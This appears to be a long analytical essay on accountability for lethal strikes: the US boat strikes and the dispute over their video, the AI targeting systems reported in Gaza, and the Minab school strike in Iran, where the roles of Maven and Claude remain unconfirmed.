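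Evidence can also remain unseen by the public for years. In November 2026, a British public inquiry released photographs of people killed during raids in Afghanistan by the SAS, a special forces regiment. The inquiry is examining allegations that the regiment killed unarmed civilians and detainees between 2010 and 2013. Several of the dead were lying in bed with apparent gunshot wounds to the head, according to a BBC report summarised by Xinhua. The inquiry's lead lawyer said the pictures seemed to contradict the soldiers' account. In *New SAS photographs raise Afghan war crimes questions*, Overton (2026) said the photographs also raised questions about failures in British military investigations. A table of cases compiled a month earlier would have omitted these raids.

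Governments add another bias by choosing which footage to publish, as the Trump administration did with clips of the 2025 boat strikes. They are unlikely to volunteer film of a strike they regard as a mistake.

No table can include the killings that cameras prevented. In an invented example, soldiers in an army without cameras murder 100 prisoners, and bystanders' films expose five of the murders. A second army is identical except that its soldiers wear cameras, which deter 60 of the murders. Film exposes 10 of the remaining 40. The second army has twice as many scandals, even though its soldiers murdered 60 fewer people.

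If soldiers learn to take prisoners out of view, as Blackman's patrol did, filmed murders will fall while the total number of murders stays the same. To find out whether murders had actually fallen, researchers would need to compare deaths in custody and on raids between units that wore cameras and units that did not. They would need to count those deaths from sources that do not depend on the cameras, such as hospital records and interviews with families.

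## The 2025 boat strikes and the fight over their video

Since September 2025, the United States has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says were smuggling drugs. The government has published short videos of dozens of these strikes. It has refused to publish the full video of the first attack, in which the military killed two people who had survived an initial strike.

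People chose these targets and ordered the strikes, so nobody can blame an autonomous weapon. The case still bears on whether footage restrains officers, because it is the fullest recent test of whether such footage is released to the public. Aircraft filmed the attack, and the military kept the recording. Officials have confirmed the order of events, and members of Congress have watched the video and argued about it in public. The same officials would handle video from an autonomous weapon and decide who could see it.

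### Four strikes on one boat

On 2 September 2025, the US military attacked a boat off Venezuela with 11 people on board. *Hegseth says Pentagon won’t release video of strike on drug boat survivors* (Flaherty, Pecorin and colleagues, 2025) gave the sequence that officials later confirmed. The first strike killed nine people, and a second about 40 minutes later killed the two survivors. Two more strikes sank the boat.

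President Trump announced the attack on social media the same day, calling it "a kinetic strike" on members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The clip the government published showed only the first strike. The killing of the survivors in the second strike came to wide attention through people who knew about the operation, not through the footage. It became a scandal in late November, after the Washington Post reported their accounts.

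Officials and reporters disagree about who was responsible for the second strike. Hegseth has said he authorised the first strike and Admiral Frank "Mitch" Bradley, a special operations commander, approved the second, according to WBHM's *Defense Department is reviewing boat strike video for possible release, Hegseth says*. The Post reported that Hegseth had ordered personnel to "kill everybody" on the boat. The White House replied that Bradley ordered the second strike, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Dem to introduce articles of impeachment against Hegseth* (2025).

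Both accounts could be true, because Hegseth could have given a general order that Bradley later applied to the survivors. But they have different legal consequences. An order to leave nobody alive is a war crime in itself. If Hegseth approved only an attack on the boat, the decision to kill the survivors was Bradley's. Video of the boat cannot show what Hegseth ordered, so an investigator would need the wording of his order and a record of what Bradley and his staff said during those 40 minutes.

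### Whether the law protected the survivors

Under the law of war, people count as shipwrecked if they are in danger in the water and are not taking hostile action. Nobody may attack them, and the parties to the conflict must collect and care for them. The Geneva Conventions apply these rules even to conflicts with armed groups, which is the kind of conflict the administration says it is fighting. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order, which subordinates must refuse.

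Shipwrecked people lose this protection if they keep fighting, so it matters what the two survivors were doing. Trying to right a boat is an obvious way to avoid drowning and does not in itself threaten anybody. According to Flaherty and colleagues, commanders ordered the second strike to kill the survivors and the last two to sink the boat. That account does not fit an argument the government could make, that the boat and its cargo were still military objectives and the survivors' deaths were incidental.

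Many lawyers reject the administration's premise that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug traffickers. If they are right, the military had no more right to kill the first nine people than the last two, because police may not kill suspected smugglers who pose no immediate threat. The argument over the video has therefore concentrated on two deaths that would be unlawful even in an armed conflict, out of at least 248 deaths by early December 2026. The full video could help show whether the two survivors were helpless, but not whether the United States is in an armed conflict.

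### What the government chose to publish

By mid-December 2025, Hegseth, Trump and US Southern Command, which runs military operations in the region, had posted edited clips of about two dozen attacks. In *Pentagon Refuses Legal Demand to Release Video* (2026), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight later counted at least 46 clips. The practice has continued. DeCamp's *US Military Executes Two People in Caribbean Boat Strike* (2026), an article for the campaigning website Antiwar.com, includes video of a strike on 5 December 2026.

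The announcements contain very little information. After a strike on 30 November 2026 that killed six people, Southern Command cited "confirmed intelligence" that the boat was involved in trafficking. It did not name the dead or give their nationalities or an exact location, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026).

Video of a boat exploding proves that the military hit it, which nobody disputes, but overhead footage can rarely settle the dispute over who was on board and what they were carrying. The strike may then destroy the evidence that could. The *Articles of Impeachment Against Secretary Peter B. Hegseth*, from the Office of Rep. Thanedar, a Democrat, made this point about the September boat and added that the boat could not have reached the United States without refuelling several times.

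The clip from 2 September was genuine but misleading. A valid digital signature would have confirmed that nobody had altered it, but viewers would still have believed that the attack ended after one explosion. Selective publication may also weaken any deterrent effect of recording. If officers see that the government publishes flattering footage and classifies damaging footage, they have little reason to fear that the public will see their worst decisions.

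### Closed showings and opposite conclusions

Trump said on 3 December 2025 that releasing the video would be "no problem". The next day, Bradley showed it to a small group of legislators in closed briefings. Axios' *"Impermissible": Congress fumes over Hegseth's Venezuela strike secrecy* (2025) reported that legislators then demanded more documents and details. Trump later said he would let Hegseth decide whether to release the video.

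Lawmakers who watched the video described it differently. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it showed two men "clinging to a piece of wood and about to go under". Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said the men were trying to flip the boat "so they could stay in the fight".

Both descriptions could fit the same video. Himes and Cotton disagreed mainly about what the men intended, and, like the viewers of the car chase in Kahan's experiment, they may have interpreted the video in ways that suited their side. Releasing it would probably not end that argument, but it would let independent experts judge whether the men could have righted the boat and whether anything in the scene had changed in the 40 minutes before the second strike.

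Members of both parties supported wider access to the video. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator who thought it would show a lawful operation, wanted everyone in Congress to see it. John Curtis, another Republican senator, said he would "err on the side of transparency" about releasing it.

Hegseth told reporters on 16 December that the public would not see the full video. But he agreed to show it to all members of the two armed services committees (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers*, 2025). Bradley briefed them the next day. Three Democrats who attended said Bradley told them the military could release part of the video without exposing secrets (Flaherty, *Adm. Bradley tells lawmakers it’s possible to release part of video*, 2025).

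Bradley's command disputed this. A spokesperson said that Bradley had no authority to release the video and had never told legislators otherwise, and that releasing it "as shown to lawmakers" would put sources and methods at risk. This contradicts Seth Moulton, one of the Democrats, who said that Bradley supported release, but it does not strictly contradict the claim that an edited version would be safe.

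### The case for secrecy

The government has reasonable arguments for keeping the full video secret. Hegseth pointed out that crews were still carrying out strikes. A clip of a few seconds reveals little about the aircraft that filmed it, but a recording of 40 minutes or more could show how long an aircraft can watch a boat, how much detail its sensors pick up and how its crew searches for survivors. Smugglers, and countries with much better air defences, could learn from that.

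Bradley's command also argued that a redacted version would give only "a thin slice" of the operation. This is true, since the video does not contain the intelligence that led the military to attack the boat. Robert Gates made a similar complaint about the Baghdad helicopter video. But the argument applies equally to the clips the government publishes, which are shorter and come with even less context.

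The secrecy argument is weakest against an edited release. Technicians could lower the resolution, remove the on-screen text and cut the parts that show how the crew searched. Flaherty reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, was "absolutely" willing to let every House member see an edited version if it did not compromise tactics. Rogers did not say whether the public should see it.

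If Graham is right about the video, secrecy also harms Bradley. Infrared video and radio recordings helped to clear Colonel Klein in the Kunduz tankers case, but Bradley cannot use the boat strike video to defend himself in public while it is classified. Hegseth cannot reasonably ask people to trust that the video supports his commander while refusing to let them check.

### Withholding travel money

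In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the armed services committees received unedited video of the strikes. Legislators had published this provision before Hegseth agreed to show both committees the September video, so the penalty may have contributed to his decision. But he was also under pressure from the press and from members of his own party.

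The penalty evidently did not get the committees everything they wanted. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the next defence bill that would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel money until the committee received unedited video of the strikes, along with several overdue reports and investigations. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026).

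The House passed its own bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress had not settled the final text by 3 December, so it could still remove the larger penalty. Even that penalty is a tiny sum in a bill worth more than a trillion dollars, and a defence secretary who thinks the video would be very damaging might accept less travel rather than hand it over.

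A budget penalty has an advantage over a lawsuit because legislators do not have to persuade a judge that the military classified the video improperly. But both penalties concern the committees' access to the video, so Hegseth could comply fully without showing the public anything.

### Two lawsuits over the video

The New York Times and POGO have each sued for the video under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The Times sued in November 2025. It wants the full aerial surveillance video of three strikes: the one on 2 September and the two after which the government had announced survivors (Savage 2025, *New FOIA Lawsuit*). POGO sued in early 2026, and the Pentagon then denied its request.

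The act allows agencies to withhold properly classified information, and judges usually give a lot of weight to the military's assessment of what would harm national security. On 12 June 2026, the Pentagon told a federal judge in New York that it had rightly withheld the videos on those grounds (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Say NYT Boat Strike Video Request Risks Security Harm*).

POGO answers that the government has already released dozens of similar videos. Those releases show that the military can edit such film safely, but they may not be enough for POGO to win. Courts generally treat secrecy as waived only for the specific information the government has already disclosed, and no official clip shows the second strike.

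POGO also cites a directive that forbids the government to keep information classified to "conceal violations of law" or avoid embarrassment. Because the rule concerns motive, the Pentagon can probably still withhold an embarrassing video if releasing it would harm national security. POGO would have to persuade a judge that the security reasons are a pretext, or that the Pentagon could remove the sensitive parts. The judge could watch the video in private to decide.

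By early December 2026, neither case was known to have produced a ruling on the videos. A similar suit led to the release of video of the Kabul drone strike, but the Pentagon had already admitted that the strike killed civilians by mistake.

### The separate case about the legal memo

On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled in a different lawsuit, brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups. They want a secret September 2025 memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows. In it, government lawyers reportedly concluded that the strikes are lawful acts in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that personnel who take part are immune from prosecution.

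ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported that Engelmayer rejected two of the government's three claims of legal privilege, those covering internal deliberations and lawyers' advice to clients. He needed more information about the third, which covers communications with the president. He therefore ordered the government to explain who had seen the memo and to give him a copy so that he could decide whether the public should see it.

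Engelmayer found strong evidence that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). An agency cannot keep its working law secret by calling it advice. But he did not order the memo's release, and his reasoning does not apply to the videos, because a video of a strike is neither legal advice nor a policy.

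If government lawyers have already used the memo to tell the people involved that they will not be prosecuted, releasing the video is unlikely to lead to charges under this administration. A later administration could withdraw the memo, but the officers would then argue that they had relied on official advice. The memo could also help explain the September decision if it shows what Bradley had been told about survivors.

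### Whether the footage changed the campaign

The military treated some survivors of later strikes differently. After a strike on a semi-submersible vessel in October 2025, the US Navy picked up two survivors, and the government sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. After another strike later that month, the military asked for a search, which Mexico took over, but the survivor was not found. Both responses came before the Post's report in late November, so the public fight over the video cannot have caused the change. Somebody inside the military may have watched the September video and decided that survivors should not be treated that way again. If so, the recording did some good without being released to the public, but there is no proof of this, and two cases do not establish a policy.

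The pace of the strikes gives a rough measure of the effect of the disclosure fight. Flaherty and colleagues put the number of attacks with published clips at about two dozen by mid-December 2025. Stassis counted 64 strikes by 16 June 2026, and Inquisitr described the strike on 30 November as the 73rd that the military had disclosed. Counting the one on 5 December as the 74th gives these rates:

| Period | Disclosed strikes | Strikes per week |
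|---|---|---|
| 2 September to 16 December 2025 | about 24 | 1.6 |
| 16 December 2025 to 16 June 2026 | about 40 | 1.5 |
| 16 June to 5 December 2026 | about 10 | 0.4 |

The military kept striking boats at almost the same rate for six months after legislators saw the video. The campaign slowed later, but the delay makes it unlikely that the video was the reason. Smugglers may have changed their routes, or the military may have needed its aircraft elsewhere.

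The number of deaths fell less than the number of strikes. Stassis reported at least 191 deaths by mid-June, and the ACLU put the total at 234 by the end of September. The Associated Press count was at least 248 after the 5 December strike, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). That is about 57 deaths in the last ten strikes, all after mid-June, or nearly six per strike, compared with three before. Some of the difference may come from how organisations count the missing, but the later strikes do not look more cautious.

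Nobody is publicly known to have been disciplined. Hegseth told legislators in December 2025 that Bradley had "made all the right calls". Because he said this before an independent inquiry had judged the strike, discipline inside the military is very unlikely, particularly as his own order is part of the dispute. Flaherty's report linked to news that a House Republican had dropped his inquiry.

The crew and commanders knew throughout the attack that aircraft were filming, and they killed the survivors anyway. They might have acted differently if they had expected an outside body to watch the video within weeks, but they had no reason to expect that. Of the five links between a recording and consequences for an officer, the first two held. Legislators then conducted a partial review, but disclosure to the public failed, and nobody with authority over Bradley acted.

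### Impeachment and the new Congress

Legislators tried several times to hold Hegseth himself responsible. Thanedar's articles of impeachment in December 2025 relied heavily on the second strike. Other Democrats filed articles in April 2026 that also cited the boat strikes, according to the Office of Rep. Larson. In September, senior House Democrats introduced a resolution to end the campaign (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026).

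The attempt to impeach Pete Hegseth that reached a vote, in November, was "largely over the war with Iran", according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* (2026). Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, had introduced eight articles in September that covered the boat strikes as well as the war, according to DeCamp's *Rep. Thomas Massie Introduces Resolution To Impeach Pete Hegseth Over Iran War* (2026). His November resolution also had eight articles, according to CBS News' *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?* (2026). In the first two articles of *Impeaching Peter Brian Hegseth, Secretary of Defense, for high crimes and misdemeanors*, Massie accused Hegseth of waging war on Iran without the approval of Congress.

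The White House called the resolution "a rogue, politically motivated effort", according to Xinhua's *White House opposes effort to impeach Hegseth* (2026). On 10 November, the House voted 211 to 204 to send it to a committee, which in effect killed it. Massie was the only Republican to vote against the referral. The result is poor evidence of how members judged the boat strikes, because many based their votes on the Iran war, party loyalty or whether impeachment was the right tool.

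Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Santaliz (2026), in *GOP House rejects Hegseth impeachment effort*, expected them to force another impeachment vote. Control of the committees may matter more, because the new chairs will be able to subpoena the video, orders and messages from 2 September and question Bradley and Hegseth under oath about who decided to kill the survivors.

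## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In the boat strikes, the main question about responsibility is which of two men decided to kill the survivors. When software proposes a target, an inquiry also has to work out whether the person who approved it made a real decision. The fault could lie in the software, the data fed into it or the rules for using it. Israel's war in Gaza and the American war on Iran are the best-known campaigns where these questions have come up.

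### Lavender and the Gospel

Israeli intelligence officers say the army used two main systems to find targets in Gaza after October 2023: the Gospel, which recommended buildings, and Lavender, which recommended people. The military has publicly described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza but had found 100 in a day with the help of software.

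Most of the other claims come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published two investigations in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. For *"Lavender"* (2024), he interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the systems. The Guardian's report relied on the same six people, so it does not independently confirm their accounts.

The officers described Lavender as a program that rated most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned from surveillance data about known members and looked for people with similar habits, such as changing phones often. Someone chose a cut-off score, and everybody above it became a potential target. At one point the list held about 37,000 names. Lowering the cut-off could add thousands of people at once, and an officer who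 later approved a single name would not see that it had been lowered.

Staff had checked a few hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to the armed groups. If that rate held for all 37,000 names on the list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the groups were thought to have no women fighters. At that speed, one person could check the whole list in about five 40-hour weeks. The check would catch women marked by mistake, but not men.

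Two of the officers said that early in the war commanders allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and a strike on a senior militant commander sometimes to kill more than 100. People, not software, set these limits, but Lavender's errors added to the harm. When it wrongly identified a man as a militant, the civilians killed in the strike on him died for no military advantage.

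The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders did not approve strikes they expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

Part of the denial is hard to believe. In a talk in early 2023, an officer who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown militants who resembled known ones. He also said people made the decisions, which fits the rest of the denial.

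The claim about civilian deaths has the best outside support. The New York Times reported in December 2024, based on military records and more than 100 interviews, that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. The 20-second figure has weaker support because it comes from a few officers describing their own work, and other units may have checked more carefully. Approval records would settle the matter, but Israel has not published them.

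The clips of air strikes that the Israeli military has published could not settle the matter. A clip may show a bomb hitting a house, but not the score assigned to the man who lived there, what the analyst looked at before approving the strike, or how many civilian deaths the commander expected. It also may not show whether the man was at home. Abraham's sources said a tracking program alerted them when a target entered his house, and that the bomb sometimes fell hours later, after he had left.

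The officer who approved the name is the easiest person to blame for such a strike, and so is a likely example of Elish's moral crumple zone. But the people who chose the cut-off score, accepted the sample test and set the civilian limits had much more influence over how many people died.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and started phoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that all schools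 would close. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

The school was next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Satellite images suggested a precision strike on the whole compound, according to Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026).

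Reported death tolls run from just over 150 to 182. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies by that evening, and warned that there were probably more. State media soon settled on 168. In March, Turse (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in *Pentagon Report*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, but 168 was probably the total number of deaths. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a toll of 156, including 120 pupils.

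Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, made the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total at no more than 168. The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran put the toll at more than 150, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

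### How a school stayed on the target list

A wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Air Force Times. The school had its own entrance, painted walls, a sports field and a website. American intelligence still listed the building as part of a naval facility.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into why the site's database entry was not corrected. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the military's target-development database, so the note never reached the people who needed it. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual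 entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and a congressional watchdog pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then used old Defense Intelligence Agency data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to New York Times reporting that Futurism summarised. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the mistake to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

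In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the target-development software contained alerts. The New Arab reported that the sources thought this had contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, the officers had both a wrong entry in front of them and alerts that it might be wrong.

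They also had time to check, because a fixed military compound is normally a "deliberate" target, which staff select well in advance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, with scrutiny from military lawyers and another human review 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Staff can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional process called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

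Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission concluded the Americans had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to verify it sufficiently. This is consistent with the old database entry, since planners may have believed that a commander was inside a building they already thought was military. But a recent tip would mean that somebody looked at the compound again shortly before the attack, which would make the failure to notice a school harder to excuse.

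### What Maven and Claude did

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Maven included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The public reports do not establish whether, for most of the targets, Claude suggested them or helped staff organise a list they already had.

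Even less is certain about AI's role in the strike on the Minab school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. American officials cited in later press reports blamed over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with Marta Bo, cited New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. Bo thought Claude was unlikely to be the main cause of the error. Claude also may not have been the only model in use. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government acknowledged in a lawsuit that it used Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran. Nothing public links Grok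 to the Minab strike.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This defence is weak while the Pentagon withholds the evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). In Abraham's account of Lavender, a human also made the final decision, but took only about 20 seconds to do so. A company also cannot explain a strike if it cannot see how the military used its model.

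Semafor's sources blamed people, and officials told the New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error". This is the best-supported account of how the mistake began. The entry was out of date years before Claude existed, and the American military has bombed the wrong buildings on bad information many times without AI. Semafor also reported that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound at Minab was known and fixed.

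But the clerical explanation covers only how the error got into the database. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI sped up decisions based on faulty intelligence and left fewer chances to verify it. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but it is hard to tell whether it applies to the school without knowing whether any software handled that target.

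The pace of the strikes is weaker evidence of rushed review than critics suggest. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can divide the work and do it beforehand. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day for the two days before the attack, they would have 480 hours, or about 29 minutes per target. That is enough time to find a school's website, if a reviewer has a reason to look for one. Unlike the officer who spent 20 seconds on a name, the reviewers may have had time to check the school's entry but trusted it without checking.

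Better software might have saved the school. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag buildings that no longer match their entry. Such flags would do little good, though, if headquarters staff ignored them. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He also warned that AI that only copies existing practice will make the same errors faster.

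### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. A preliminary inquiry had pointed to American responsibility by 11 March. The military then opened a fuller investigation and interviewed service members involved. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence.

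By then much of the work on the inquiry was done, and Central Command was reviewing the findings about its own strike. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Members of Congress publicly demanded it on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks. Investigating a strike can take longer during a war, in a country American investigators cannot enter, but the most important evidence about this one is in American files.

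In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and called for full compensation. It said the Americans were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly rather than just negligently. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

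Most of the mission's argument is convincing because the school was easy to recognise and showed no sign of military use. The finding about officers' awareness of the risk is harder to prove from outside. For its whole report on Iran, the mission had 73 witnesses, satellite imagery, video, photographs, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). A painted wall in a satellite image proves that officers could have known about the school. Whether they were aware of the risk depends on what information reached them, mainly the alerts that CNN's sources described.

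Bo went further than the mission. She said it would be hard to deny that the strike's planners either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. That seems too strong on the public evidence. An officer who honestly believed the building was a naval facility did not intend to attack children, even if she had checked badly. Such an officer would be reckless if she saw the alert, understood it and approved the target anyway. As in the ambulance case, even recklessness would probably not be enough under the Rome Statute.

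### Who knew what, and which record would show it

At least six people or offices share responsibility for the strike on the school. The table summarizes the public reporting on each and lists the record an investigator would need.

| Person or office | Reported part in the strike | Record that would show what they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Noticed by 2019 that the building had become a school | The note itself, and a list of everyone who opened it |
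| Database owner | Left the building listed as a naval facility | The entry's edit history, and the sign-off for each later review |
| Target approver | Approved the entry, possibly despite alerts | The time of each alert, who dismissed it, and any vetting request |
| Commander | Ordered the strike | The approved target list, the legal advice, and any report of an Iranian commander at the site |
| Software maker | Supplied Maven or Claude, whose role here is unconfirmed | Queries and outputs for the site, the software version, and tests with outdated data |
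| Defence secretary | Cut civilian-protection staff and emphasised lethality | Staffing decisions, and warnings about the lists of protected sites |

The analyst has the best defence, having done what the other reviewers failed to do. An investigator would still ask whether the analyst told anyone in charge of the target database or assumed the tool would pass the note on.

The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old database and its late replacement. Its share of the fault may be many small failures over a decade, under several directors, with no single person who knew about the school and left it on the list. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci found that this kind of culpability gap occurs in large bureaucracies even without AI. Public accountability is still possible, because an agency's director can explain to Congress why two systems never exchanged information. When Bloomberg asked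 about the flaws, the agency only praised its analysts' thoroughness in general terms.

The approver is most exposed to blame if CNN's sources are right. The alerts would mean that identifiable people made a choice, and the strike could not be put down to a vague institutional failure, but much depends on how the alerts were worded and how many there were. If the software marked half of the target list as out of date, an officer could not tell from the alert that the school mattered more than the other targets, and a superior who gave her no time to check them would be at least as responsible as she was. If only a few targets had alerts, ignoring one would be much harder to excuse. An investigator therefore needs the alerts for the whole list as well as the one for the school.

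The commander cannot simply blame the database, because the duty of precaution applies to whoever decides on the attack. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he struggled to find people for the work. Leaders who allowed that decline therefore share some of the responsibility.

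The software makers' responsibility depends on what Maven did with the old entry. If it displayed a clear warning and an officer dismissed it, the software worked. If it presented the entry as current, or ranked the compound highly without showing the age of the imagery, Palantir's designers and the military staff who configured the software would have to explain why. Bo said that planners can choose which data such a platform uses, and thought that failing to set this up properly would itself breach the duty of precaution. The case against Anthropic is even weaker, because no public evidence shows that Claude processed the target.

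Defence Secretary Hegseth's responsibility is mostly political. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's cuts had stopped the centre from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. Bryant has a reason to defend his old office, and he acknowledged that the lists were already known to be out of date when he worked there. Nobody has shown that an update would have covered the school in Minab in time. But if Hegseth received a written warning about the lists and cut the staff anyway, he would owe Congress an explanation even if he didn't know the school existed.

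### What the video from Minab proved

While the Pentagon stayed silent, outsiders worked out who had fired the missile. Iranian state media circulated film of people digging through the school's smoking rubble, but it didn't show what had destroyed the building. Another video showed a missile coming down near the school. Experts told Reuters that it appeared to be a Tomahawk, a long-range American cruise missile. Hindustan Times' *Investigation* reproduces a frame from the video along with images from Bellingcat, an investigative group that works with public footage. Bellingcat located the scene and used the video and satellite imagery to identify the weapon. No other country in the war fires Tomahawks, so the evidence pointed to the United States.

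Material from Iran had to be treated with caution because the government had shut down the internet, families feared punishment for talking to foreign journalists, and the authorities used the dead children for propaganda. Film of the bombing could still be genuine even if the government wanted to exploit it. Satellite images from a commercial company and statements by American officials supported the same conclusion. According to Shalev, the head of Central Command, Brad Cooper, said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

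The video showed a missile landing near the school, but the Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself. Despite the identification, President Trump said four months after the strike, "I don't think it was us." He added that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that investigators might never establish whose fault it was.

No video from Minab could show why the missile was aimed at a school. Bo reads the preliminary findings as showing that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, so the missile probably went where its planners sent it. A perfect recording from an American drone would therefore show an accurate hit on a building listed as a naval facility on the target list. The public knows about the analyst's note, the uncorrected entry and the alerts only because officials talked to reporters, mostly anonymously, about files that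 the Pentagon has not released.
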